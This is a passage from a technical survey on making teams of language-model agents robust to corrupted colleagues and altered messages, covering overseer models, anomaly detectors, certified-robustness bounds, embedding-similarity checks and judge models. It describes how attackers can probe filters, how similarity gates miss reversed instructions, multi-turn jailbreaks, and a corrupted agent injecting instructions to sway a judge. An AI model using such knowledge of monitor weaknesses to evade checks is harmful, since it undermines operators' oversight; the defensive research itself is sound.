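SAIGuard blocks a harmful message from outside the team or replaces it with a harmless prompt. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again. This can work better than Xue and colleagues' reconstruction, because the sender still has all the information and doesn't need to recover it from a damaged copy, but only if the attacker can't alter the second message too. An ordinary digital signature would also reveal any change in transit, without a model of normal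 messages, so a team needs an anomaly detector least for this kind of attack.

If the sender itself is corrupted, its rewritten message will be corrupted too. Repeated requests could even help the attacker, who can try different wordings to see which ones SAIGuard accepts. The reconstruction error doesn't show whether the sender or the channel is at fault, so a system that relies on new messages needs another way to tell, or at least a limit on the number of attempts.

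Another option is to have a language model correct the suspicious text. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an overseer that follows the whole conversation and can raise an alert or rewrite a message. The paper demonstrates the overseer in two case studies and assumes that nobody can compromise it. An overseer that reads the text can at least notice a "not". But it has to decide what the message should have said, and if it bases that decision on the other agents' messages, it will erase information that only one agent has. The lone warning about the bank account might become "I have checked the invoice and found no problems". That is worse than blocking the warning, because it adds a ninth recommendation to pay.

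Teams that exchange vectors can face the same difficulty. In one of Xue and colleagues' scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, only one unit can locate the enemy and has to tell the others. If an attacker entirely removed the enemy's position from that unit's message, no other message would contain it, and any position a reconstructor produced would be made up.

### Comparing the decisions that messages lead to

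Sun and colleagues describe a different kind of detector in an appendix to their paper on the Ablated Message Ensemble. It compares the actions that messages lead to, rather than the messages themselves. The agent uses a policy trained to act on a single message to compute the action that each message would lead to on its own. It then takes the median of these actions and measures each action's distance from it, which Sun and colleagues call the action bias. In twenty episodes with a team of two hacked agents and six honest ones, the hacked agents had a clearly larger average bias.

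This carries over to text more easily than a reconstruction error because it doesn't need a measure of distance between texts, which embeddings provide only imperfectly. Changing "wrong" to "right" in a warning about the account number may barely change the embedding, but it changes the decision. The accounts agent could apply the method with nine calls to its model, one for each message, and a fixed list of answers.

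For a single pay-or-hold decision, however, the detector doesn't change the result of a majority vote. It flags the messages that lead to the minority answer, and removing them can't change the majority answer. If six messages lead the agent to pay and three lead it to hold the payment, the agent pays whether or not the detector removes those three.

The detector could be more useful for judging senders over time, which is how Sun and colleagues tested it. The accounts agent could record how often each colleague's message leads to a minority decision and trust those with high rates less. But an attacker who rarely lies can keep a good record. A corrupted colleague who lies about one invoice in twenty has a rate of 5%, while an honest one who makes two mistakes in twenty has a rate of 10%. An honest colleague who often notices what the others miss would have a higher rate than both.

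Sun and colleagues want to use the detector to strengthen the Ensemble. With 30 agents, three of them corrupted, the Ensemble keeps its guarantee for numerical actions only if its subsets contain at most five messages. If the agent first removes one corrupted message, 28 messages remain, two of them corrupted, and the subsets can contain up to eight.

They acknowledge that the detector's accuracy has no guarantee, and a mistake can void the defence's own guarantee. Suppose the agent accidentally removes an honest message and still increases the subset size to eight. All three corrupted messages remain among the 28, so only about 35% of the subsets contain honest messages alone, while the guarantee requires more than half. With subsets of five, 54% would still have been entirely honest, and the guarantee would have held. In this example, an agent can therefore remove suspicious messages fairly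 safely, as long as it doesn't rely on the removal being correct.

The accounts agent could also keep the flagged message and send the invoice to a person. In the lone-warning example, eight messages support paying and one supports holding the payment, so the detector flags the warning. A person who checks the bank account will find the problem, whereas an agent that deletes the message will pay. But a detector with many false alarms will waste people's time, and corrupted agents can add to the delays by sending odd messages.

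## LipsLev and bounds on how far a changed message can move the output

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a false message can change the output, whereas a detector does nothing about the messages it misses. The bound is a number L such that moving the messages by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance, so an attacker limited to small changes in the messages can change the output only slightly.

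### From a margin to a safe radius

Suppose a distributor has to choose between ordering more stock and waiting, and its network gives each option a score. With the honest messages, ordering leads by 6 points. Suppose also that this lead has a Lipschitz bound of 2, so it changes by at most 2 points for every unit of distance the messages move. To reverse the decision, an attacker has to remove all 6 points, which means moving the messages by at least 3 units. In general:

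> safe radius = margin / L

If an attacker changes all 27 numbers in the distributor's messages by half a unit, the messages move a straight-line distance of √(27 × 0.5²), or about 2.6. This is within the radius, so the distributor still orders more stock. But replacing a single report of (12, 10, 8) with (0, 0, 30) moves the messages by about 27 units, which is outside the radius, so the bound no longer guarantees that decision.

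Finding a small L is hard. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the usual method, which bounds each layer of the network separately and multiplies the results. The product is a valid bound but often much too large, because the network would reach it only if every layer stretched the same change as far as it can. Ten layers that each at most double a distance give L = 1,024, and a margin of 6 then gives a radius of only 0.006. Designers therefore often constrain L during training.

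### Intervals in multi-agent reinforcement learning

In *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took bounds on small changes and applied them to learning agents that send messages. They object that the Ablated Message Ensemble assumes a limited number of bad messages, when in practice every channel can carry errors. Their system, CroMAC, instead lets every number in every message change by up to ε. They need some limit because nothing can protect an agent if an attacker can change all its messages at will.

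CroMAC uses interval bound propagation instead of a single constant L. This method tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. Suppose one unit of the network doubles the first number it receives and subtracts the second, so it computes 14 from (12, 10). If both inputs can be off by 0.5, the result lies between 12.5 and 15.5. Repeating this through the layers gives an interval for the value of each action. If the lowest value of one action is above the highest value of every other, no permitted change can alter the choice. Training penalises overlaps between the intervals.

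The certificate's intervals are sound for the part of the network that chooses actions, but the path from an altered message to an action has no complete proof. Yuan and colleagues compute the intervals around an encoding of the environment's true state, which the agents can't see when they act. They then train a second encoder to produce roughly the same encoding from the messages, but they don't prove a limit on how much the two encodings can differ. They also need a factor for how much an error of ε in the messages can change the encoding. Their derivation of this factor subtracts two error terms that it should add, and in the end they choose the factor by experiment.

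### Counting edits

Straight-line distances and intervals both need messages with a fixed number of entries, but texts vary in length. The standard alternative is edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

Edit distance is a metric. It is zero for identical texts and positive for all others. It is the same in both directions, because insertions and deletions undo each other and every replacement can be reversed. Turning text A into text C never takes more edits than turning A into B and then B into C, so if those two steps take three and four edits, seven are enough to turn A into C. *AdaptDel* (2025) points out that the symmetry depends on which edits are allowed. For example, an attacker who can delete but not insert may be able to shorten a text but not restore it.

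Being a metric doesn't make it a measure of meaning. Turning "wrong" into "right" takes five edits, while turning it into "incorrect" takes eight.

### LipsLev

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, developed LipsLev, the first method to train text classifiers with a Lipschitz bound in edit distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of Lipschitz-bounded networks, describes it as a first step into natural language. The classifiers are small convolutional networks:

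1. The network turns each character into a vector.
2. A convolutional layer slides a window of five or ten characters along the text and computes 100 numbers at each position.
3. The network adds up these numbers over all positions, and a final layer turns the sums into a score for each class.

Edit distance applies to characters, but the layers pass on vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use an extension, ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. They prove a limit on how much each layer can stretch ERP distance, then multiply these limits to get one for the whole network.

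With ordinary training, the product was far too large. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, one version had a constant of about 2,850, and the method couldn't certify a single sentence. LipsLev solves this by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant, both during and after training. This makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz, so one edit changes the lead by at most 1. If the right class leads by 2.7, no two edits can change the answer, and verifying this takes only one run of the classifier.

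On AG-News, which asks for the topic of short news texts, the best version classified 74.80% of the unaltered texts correctly. The bound guaranteed a correct classification after any single edit for 38.80% of the texts, and after any two edits for 13.93%. Computing it took less than a hundredth of a second per text. Testing every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants of one text, took 29 seconds on average and showed that 62.07% of the texts stayed correctly classified. The bound therefore fails to certify more than a third of these texts, but it is about 3,000 times as fast as testing every edit.

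The constraint also lowers accuracy a lot. In a comparison on SST-2, classifiers with ordinary training were right 86 to 89% of the time and 1-Lipschitz ones 63 to 67%. A classifier that always gave the more common answer would be right about 56% of the time.

Short texts were harder to certify than long ones. On AG-News, the certified texts averaged 259 characters and the rest averaged 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a one-character change tends to affect the meaning of a longer text less. Messages between agents are often short, which counts against using the method on them.

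### CERT-ED

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) gets a guarantee for edits without examining the layers. It uses randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. CERT-ED deletes each word with a fixed probability, say 90%, and classifies what is left, then repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common answer. This is close to the Ablated Message Ensemble, with words in place of messages.

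The proof is also similar. A changed word can only affect the copies in which it survives. If an attacker changes r words, all of them disappear from a share 0.9ʳ of the copies, and the votes from those copies stay the same. At worst, every other vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead shrinks by at most

> 2 × (1 − 0.9ʳ)

Even a unanimous answer, which has a lead of 1, is safe against at most six changed words, because the formula requires a lead of 0.94 for six and 1.04 for seven. Deleting more words raises this limit but leaves the model with less text to read.

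Across five datasets, the median radius ranged from two to eight words. The table compares the two methods on AG-News, where CERT-ED deleted 80% of the words.

| | LipsLev | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
| One edit changes | One character | One word |
| Accuracy without an attack | 74.80% | 93.33% |
| Certificate | 38.80% of texts correct and safe for one edit, 13.93% for two | Median radius of two edits |
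| Certainty | Always valid | 95% confidence |
| Model runs per text | 1 | 5,000 |

CERT-ED is better than LipsLev in most respects. It defends against an attacker who can replace a whole word with any other, and its accuracy is only 1.5 points below that of the same model without the defence. Some of the difference from LipsLev arises because that model, RoBERTa, was pretrained on a large amount of text. The main disadvantages of CERT-ED are that it needs thousands of runs and that a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because the votes are only a sample.

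CERT-ED lost the most accuracy on IMDB film reviews, falling from 93.47% to 88.26%. Huang and colleagues think this may be because a single word, such as "not", can decide whether a review is positive. CERT-ED's certificate also covers insertions, which earlier smoothing methods often left out. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models but covers only word replacements, so its certificate no longer holds if even one word is inserted.

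### Lipschitz bounds for transformers

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers, which include RoBERTa and almost all large language models. A transformer's central operation is self-attention, which updates each token's vector using a weighted mixture of the others. Luo and colleagues explain that standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound, because how much it can amplify a small change grows with the size of the vectors and the length of the text.

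Bounds exist for inputs within a limited region. One of them contains the factor n(n + 1) for a text of n tokens, which is 10,100 for 100 tokens in a single layer. Researchers have also changed the attention formula so that a bound exists for vectors of any size. In the designs that Luo and colleagues describe, such as L2 self-attention, this bound still grows with the length of the text.

Another difficulty, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention, is that transformers read text as tokens, and changing one character can change how a word is split into them. A single edit may therefore replace several vectors at once. *WARP* (2026) does derive a radius for transformers from a margin and a Lipschitz bound, but the radius applies to a vector inside the model and doesn't establish which changes to the text would move that vector too far.

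In edit distance, however, every model that outputs probabilities has a Lipschitz bound. The lead of one answer over another always lies between −1 and 1, and different texts are at least one edit apart, so the lead changes by at most 2 per edit. No lead exceeds 1, so this bound can never guarantee that the answer stays the same after even one edit.

Smoothing lowers the bound. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates the CERT-ED result as a limit on how much an answer's share of the votes can change. If the method deletes 90% of the words, r edits can change that share by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ, which is no more than 0.1 per edit. This limit holds for any transformer because the proof depends only on the random deletions. A language model can therefore have a useful Lipschitz bound in edit distance if it answers from a small fraction of the words.

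### When the attacker writes the whole message

A radius of two characters or two words guarantees very little against a corrupted agent, which writes its whole message itself. The certificate could still apply if the radius were large enough to cover a complete rewrite. Suppose the accounts agent puts all nine messages into one prompt and each is 60 words long. Replacing two of them with texts of the same length takes up to 120 word edits. For a unanimous vote to be safe against 120 edits, CERT-ED would have to delete about 99.4% of the words, and the model would have to decide from an average of about three of the original 540.

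The Ablated Message Ensemble can handle two complete rewrites much more easily. With subsets of one message, it drops eight of the nine messages and keeps all 60 words of the other. Both methods discard most of the input, but the Ensemble discards whole messages, which are the units the attacker controls.

The second problem, as with "wrong" and "right", is that some small edits should change the decision. Changing one letter turns "The payment is now approved" into "The payment is not approved", and a classifier that ignores this edit is making a mistake.

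The number of edits between two texts that call for different decisions limits how stable a correct classifier can be. If the texts are d edits apart and the classifier gets both right, their certified radii can add up to at most d − 1. Otherwise, some text on the shortest path between them would lie within both radii, and the classifier would have to give it both decisions. For the "now" and "not" sentences, d is 1, so a classifier that gets both right must have a radius of zero around each. If it has a certified radius of one edit around either sentence and gets that sentence right, it must get the other wrong.

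This makes high certified accuracy on AG-News less impressive for a payment decision. Adding "not" to a news article rarely changes its topic. On SST-2, where adding "not" often reverses the right answer, LipsLev certified at most 1.83% of the sentences for two edits. SST-2's shorter sentences may explain part of this, but deciding whether to pay or hold is more like judging whether a film review is positive than identifying a news article's topic.

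### Typing errors and garbled text

Other small changes should not affect the output. Agents and people mistype words, poor connections garble characters, and software that reads scanned invoices confuses similar letters. An attacker may also misspell words deliberately to get them past a classifier. Bounds in edit distance suit these cases well because there is an original text, the change is small, and the meaning usually stays the same.

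A company could use these bounds for a classifier with a narrow task, such as sending each incoming message to the right department. The bounds are more useful for errors that occur before the sender signs the message, such as a misread scan, because digital signatures already reveal changes in transit.

Even then, exact values need a separate check, like the one in Pandey and colleagues' system. A scanning error that turns €18,400 into €13,400 is a single edit, as is one wrong digit in an account number, and the accounts agent should detect both.

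### Smoothing for agents that exchange positions

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* seems to bring such certificates to teams of language-model agents. In its main simulation, ten GPT-3.5 Turbo agents are arranged in a ring. Each holds a number between 0 and 1 that represents a position or an opinion. The agents exchange these numbers with their neighbours and try to agree on a common value.

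An agent defends itself by adding random noise to the numbers it has received, asking its model for a new position, repeating this several times, and taking a trimmed average of the answers. It also questions each neighbour repeatedly, with slight variations, to check that the neighbour's reports are consistent.

The main theorem divides the possible decisions into regions. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that the noisy decision falls in the most likely region, and p_B an upper limit for the second most likely. The most likely region stays the same if the received numbers move by less than

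> (σ / 2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.13. This covers an agent that reports 0.40 instead of 0.30, but not one that reports 0.90.

This result follows from an established theorem on randomized smoothing, but it doesn't quite describe the agents' defence, because the theorem is about the most likely region and the agents average their answers. If 60% of the runs return 0.2 and 40% return 0.8, the most likely region contains 0.2, but the average is 0.44, which may fall in a region that contains none of the answers.

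The paper also claims that errors fade as they pass from agent to agent, and that a larger radius lets the team tolerate more corrupted agents. It supports both claims with approximate formulas and informal arguments rather than proofs, so the evidence for the team as a whole is experimental. With corrupted agents present, the honest agents ended up 0.1251 away from their undisturbed positions on average, and the defence reduced this to 0.0129. The repeated questions protect less than they may seem to, because a corrupted agent can give the same false answer every time.

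More importantly, the messages are numbers. The theorem needs a distance between messages and a way to add noise to them, and both are easy here only because each message is a position. There is no obvious way to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to "hold the payment". One could add noise to an embedding of the sentence, but the certificate would then apply to the embedding rather than the sentence. The experiment shows that language-model agents can use a distance-based defence when they exchange numbers, which is useful for drones that report coordinates but doesn't help the accounts agent.

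### Certificates over several turns

Agents often exchange messages over many rounds, which weakens a guarantee that covers only one. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with at least 95% probability in each round, the guarantee for 20 rounds is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to slow this decline in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They study users who try to get harmful content from a chatbot, but the same arithmetic applies to agents that talk to each other.

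They embed conversations and sort them into a few clusters. They then estimate how likely the model is to stay safe when a conversation stays in one cluster, and separately when it moves to another. Since most turns stay within a cluster, where the model is safer, the combined bound is higher than one that assumes the worst turn every time. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.44 to 0.55 for five turns and from 0.20 to 0.32 for ten.

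These "certified" figures are less certain than they sound, because they depend on a probability that Liu and colleagues estimate from samples. The theorem requires the model to keep most of its safety margin with this probability from every safe state, against every permitted attack. Liu and colleagues also show how to derive the probability from Lipschitz bounds on the conversation, but acknowledge that the resulting guarantee is zero in many practical settings.

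In the experiments, the attacker could change at most five characters of a reference message in each turn. Liu and colleagues also tested a Crescendo-style attack, which begins with harmless requests and gradually moves to harmful ones. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack, because each message is a new text rather than a slightly edited one. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of these conversations over five turns and 62% over ten. Both rates are above the bounds, but a more persuasive attacker could push them below the bounds without contradicting the theorem.

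Multi-turn certificates therefore extend the guarantee to longer conversations, but not to freely written messages. Liu and colleagues note that their framework could cover changes in meaning if someone supplied a single-turn certificate that did so, such as one based on the distance between sentence embeddings.

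## Sentence embeddings as a substitute for distance between messages

Edit distance counts changes in wording, whereas embeddings are meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. If they did so reliably, agents could apply medians, trimming and Lipschitz bounds to ordinary messages. Several newer defences, such as BlindGuard and PRA-RAG, already rely on embeddings. To substitute for distance between messages, the distance between embeddings would have to behave mathematically like a distance, follow meaning, and separate messages that call for different decisions.

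### How an encoder learns

A sentence encoder, the network that computes embeddings, is usually a transformer. Developers typically train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. They adjust the network so that the vectors of paired texts point in similar directions, and away from the vectors of other texts in the same batch. Most of those other texts are about something else, so the network can do well by recognising topics. This training does much less to teach it to distinguish a sentence from its negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, adds that the main benchmarks for encoders favour tasks like search and clustering, which hardly test this ability.

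The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

> cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Typical values differ between encoders. For sentence pairs that people had rated as almost unrelated, Cao found similarities mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family of encoders gave values between 0.6 and 1. A similarity of 0.8 can therefore indicate a good match with one encoder and very little with another.

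### One minus cosine is not a metric, but the angle is

Software often converts cosine similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, this distance is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293 between neighbouring vectors and 1 between the outer two. The path through the middle vector has a total length of 0.586, which is shorter than the direct path. This violates the triangle inequality, one of the defining properties of a metric.

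The violation matters because the bound on the geometric median uses the triangle inequality in its first two steps. Fortunately it is easy to avoid. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) confirms that the angle itself is a metric, and in the example 45 and 45 degrees do add up to 90. Another option is straight-line distance between vectors of length 1. *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) derives its relation to the cosine in one line:

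> |u − v|² = 2 × (1 − cos(u, v))

The square root of one minus the cosine is therefore a metric too. In the example, it gives 0.541 for each short step and 1 for the long one.

These metrics compare the directions of embeddings, though, and different texts can have the same embedding. Many encoders ignore everything after a fixed number of tokens, often 512, so two long reports that differ only in their last paragraph get identical embeddings. The distance between them is then zero, and a defence that uses only the embeddings cannot distinguish them.

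### Negations and swapped roles

A small angle between two sentence embeddings does not always indicate a similar meaning. Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, and with a negated version. None of nine encoders placed the paraphrase closer to the headline than the negation. One gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

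The headline is an especially bad case. Among sentence pairs that people had rated above 0.8, the encoders placed the second sentence closer to the first than the negation 77% of the time on average. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so about half the time, which means they place a negated sentence about as close as a loose paraphrase.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on about 13,000 sentences. Its software converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element and turns the graph back into text. The paper then checked whether the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase.

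| Change | Example | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | "large" becomes "small" | 31% |
| Negation | "approve" becomes "disapprove" | 29% |
| Roles swapped | "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake" | 21% |
| Detail removed | "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The snake bites" | 10% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | "snake" becomes "animal" | 9% |

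The encoders did much better when the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, which suggests that they respond strongly to wording.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates wording from meaning more carefully. Changing a word or two is usually enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. Frias therefore wrote four variants of each of 20 texts. Two kept the original decision and two reversed it, and in each pair one variant was worded similarly to the original and the other differently.

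Frias first compared similarly worded reversals with differently worded restatements, the combination that people tend to produce naturally. In 13 of 18 tests, every reversal scored higher than every restatement. But when the amount of shared wording was the same, the two best encoders gave the higher score to the text that kept the decision in 79 to 90% of comparisons. Their embeddings contain information about reversals, but differences in wording can easily outweigh it. An attacker can choose the wording, so a defender can't count on the amount of shared wording being equal. The samples were small, with ten pairs for each combination and task, and only one person labelled them.

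Frias also audited a working system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity is below 0.60. It missed all 56 harmful changes, whose similarities ranged from 0.83 to almost 1. One, which changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored in nearly the same range, from 0.87 to 0.99.

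The same problem affects filters that remove duplicates. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, includes one that treats texts with a similarity of at least 0.95 as redundant. In Frias's tests, it dropped the dissenting text in 20 to 90% of cases, depending on the encoder. If the accounts agent filtered its messages this way, it could lose the only warning about the bank account even without an attack.

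### Short and long messages

The evidence on longer texts is mixed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Adding "very well" to "may be available" produced a similarity of 0.96, while a negation that reversed the meaning produced a higher similarity of 0.98.

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) reports that embedding distance separated rewordings that changed the meaning from those that kept it much more reliably for paragraphs than for short questions. For each of 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings that kept the meaning and 15 that changed it, and three other models checked them. Koomullil then counted the questions for which every changed version lay farther from the original than every faithful one. These made up 30% of the questions with one encoder and 20% with another. For 64 paragraphs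 of around 110 tokens, the figures were 100% and 98%.

The paragraph edits were probably large, so this result may not be a good reason to make agents write longer messages. With the first encoder, the median gap in squared distance between the nearest changed version and the farthest faithful one was 0.39. By the formula above, in at least half of the paragraphs even the nearest changed version had a similarity of no more than about 0.8 to the original. Changing a single word in 110 tokens would be unlikely to move an embedding that far, so we can infer little from the result about an attacker who changes only one number.

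For the short questions, the results depended heavily on the kind of change. When the faithful rewordings changed only spacing, capitals and punctuation, swapping a name moved the embedding farther than any of the rewordings did for 97% of the questions, and negation did so for 87%. When the rewordings restructured the sentence and the harmful edit changed a single attribute, such as a date, the figure was 45%. Koomullil made this breakdown after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory.

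### Two account numbers

Suppose the accounts agent receives one of these two messages:

> "I have checked the invoice. Pay €18,400 to the account ending in 3035."
>
> "I have checked the invoice. Pay €18,400 to the account ending in 3053."

The supplier owns the first account and a fraudster owns the second. The messages differ only in the order of two digits.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 13 encoders represent numbers in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. One question might ask who owns over 15% of a company, with answers that give Alice a stake of 20% or 5%. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, the encoders did no better than guessing.

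Judging which number is larger is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, so these results don't prove that a difference between account numbers would go unnoticed. In another experiment, closer to the invoice case, Deng and colleagues embedded 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholding, with the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Versions with neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1, while the numbers alone were easier to tell apart. The shared text apparently determines most of the embedding, which is a problem for invoices, where long messages may differ in a single digit.

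An encoder that matched human judgements of similarity perfectly might still not separate the two messages. On the rating scale that Cao describes, 0.6 means two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. Which information is important depends on the decision. An agent that files messages by supplier can ignore the account number, but an agent that makes payments can't, so no single distance between texts can suit both. Conversely, "Hold the payment" and "Don't send any money until someone has phoned the supplier" share few words but lead to the same action.

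Frias's audit included another such change, from "must" to "should". In one of the two test sets, every instruction weakened this way scored higher than every faithful rewrite. If "you must phone the supplier before paying" became "you should", the accounts agent might treat the call as optional.

Better encoders may help. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some encoders distinguish negations from harmless insertions and others don't. Cao improved the results by giving more weight to the coordinates that respond to negation, but advises using the original weights for other tasks such as search, which depends more on topic. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) states a similar trade-off in its title. A company could use one encoder for search and another for checking messages, but it would still have to test the message-checking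 encoder on the changes that affect the company's decisions.

### What a certificate over embeddings covers

A certificate can cover a whole region of embeddings. Suppose a small network takes an embedding as input and decides whether to pay. A verification program may be able to prove that the network makes the same decision for every vector in the ball of radius ε around the embedding of "Hold the payment", even though the ball contains infinitely many vectors.

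It is hard to find out which texts the ball contains. An encoder turns texts into vectors, but there is no way to turn an arbitrary vector back into the texts that would produce it. Someone has to write a message and embed it to find out whether it is in the ball. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴⁰ strings of 60 words, so nobody can check them all.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, called this the "embedding gap" and measured its effect on two tasks: recognising questions about whether a chatbot is human and recognising medical questions. They reduced each embedding to 30 numbers and used cubes instead of balls. When each number could change by 0.005, they could prove that the decision stayed the same throughout 89% of the cubes for the first task and 98% for the second. But the cubes contained only 2% and 0.1% of the reworded sentences they generated.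 When each number could change by 0.05, the cubes contained 38% and 28% of the rewordings, but they could verify none of the cubes for the first task and only 5% for the second.

Fitting a box around each sentence and several of its rewordings gave better results. The best boxes contained 48% and 29% of the generated rewordings. After the networks were specially trained, a more precise verification program could prove the result for up to 46% of boxes in the first task and 83% in the second. So the gap can be reduced, at least for small networks with narrow tasks.

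A region can also contain texts that it shouldn't. One model, rewording a question about whether the user was talking to a human, produced a question about enjoying conversation. If both questions lie in a verified region, the network is guaranteed to make the mistake of treating them alike. For the accounts agent, a ball large enough to include ordinary rewordings would probably include both the supplier's account number and the fraudster's. The certificate would then guarantee the same decision for both accounts.

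To avoid unknown texts, Koomullil certifies only rewordings listed in advance. The largest distance from the original text to any listed rewording limits how much the text's similarity to a stored document can change. The proof holds for every rewording on the list, but an attacker can send a text that isn't on it.

### Entailment, contradiction and judges

A vote doesn't need to know how far apart two answers are, only whether they count as the same. Three kinds of check can decide this:

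- **Mutual entailment.** An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "the account number is wrong" and "the account number is incorrect" do.
- **Contradiction.** Two answers can stay together unless one contradicts the other. ReliabilityRAG uses this check.
- **A language model as judge.** The judge reads both answers and decides whether they agree on a stated question, such as whether to pay.

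Grouping messages by mutual entailment is often too strict for recommendations. "Hold the payment because the account has changed" implies "hold the payment", but not the other way round, so seven honest colleagues who each give a different reason for holding the payment could be split into seven groups. Grouping messages that don't contradict each other can be too loose, because "I have looked at the invoice" contradicts neither "pay" nor "hold" and could join either group. If the possible decisions are known, it is better to check which one each message implies, for example by testing whether it entails "the company should hold the payment".

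The checks can also flag true answers as false. The main detector in *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) combined embeddings, entailment and a comparison of individual tokens, and Sinha set its threshold to catch about 95% of the false answers. When the false answers were correct answers to other questions, the detector flagged none of the true ones. On three collections of errors that language models had made by accident, it flagged 100%, 88% and 50% of the true answers. The table compares several methods on the first of these collections.

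| Method | False answers caught | True answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 95% | 100% |
| One entailment model | 94% | 100% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 67% | 7% |

The judge caught fewer false answers, but this doesn't explain why it also flagged fewer true ones. Sinha estimates that a detector of the older kind, set to catch 67% of false answers, would still flag about 78% of true answers. The judge, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But a proof can't safely rely on a judge that misses a third of false answers, and comparing an answer with a source is similar to, but not the same as, deciding whether two answers belong in the same group.

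Koomullil reports that, on questions with planted contradictions, a contradiction check caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers, while a cosine threshold that caught every contradiction wrongly blocked at least 26.6% of them. Planted errors may be unusually easy to find, as they were in Sinha's tests. Frias found that an entailment model worked fairly well on one set of altered instructions but was close to guessing on another, separately written set. Anyone who uses such a model to count votes should therefore test it on messages that its developers didn't write.

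Koomullil's three judge models, each from a different company, gave the same verdict on 95% of the rewordings they checked. This is encouraging, although models can make the same mistake.

### Seven votes to two

As with the Ensemble at k = 1, a result of seven votes to two for holding the payment survives two corrupted senders, because each can change the lead of five by at most two. A misgrouped answer can do the same damage, since it also moves a vote from one side to the other. The result therefore survives two changed votes in total, whether a corrupted sender or a mistake in grouping changed them:

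> 2 × (corrupted votes + misgrouped votes) < lead

Two corrupted senders use up this allowance. A single misgrouped answer then raises the left side to 6, above the lead of 5, so the guarantee no longer holds. A unanimous vote has a lead of 9, so the guarantee holds even with two grouping mistakes and two corrupted senders.

Even rare grouping mistakes can matter. If a judge puts one answer in 100 in the wrong group, independently of the others, about 9% of votes with nine answers contain at least one mistake. The count-based guarantee then holds only with some probability, and that probability is only as accurate as the estimate of the judge's error rate.

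The formula also assumes that one mistake changes one vote, but whether this is true depends on how the software groups the answers. Suppose it compares all 36 pairs of answers and links every pair that the judge marks as equivalent. If it links A to B and B to C, all three join the same group. One mistaken link between a "hold" answer and a "pay" answer then puts all nine answers in one group. Sorting each answer into a fixed list of decisions avoids this, and takes nine calls instead of 36.

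### When the judge reads the attacker's text

The error rate above applies to ordinary mistakes. A corrupted colleague can also write a message to influence the judge, for instance by including false instructions for grouping the answers. If the judge reads all nine messages in one prompt, a single corrupted message can affect where all nine votes go. The limit of two corrupted messages then no longer limits the number of corrupted votes.

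If the judge reads each message in a separate call and chooses from a fixed list, each message can affect only its own classification. This gains the attacker nothing, since a corrupted sender already controls its own vote. The two corrupted colleagues still have only two votes, as long as the calls are isolated from each other, which the Ensemble also requires.

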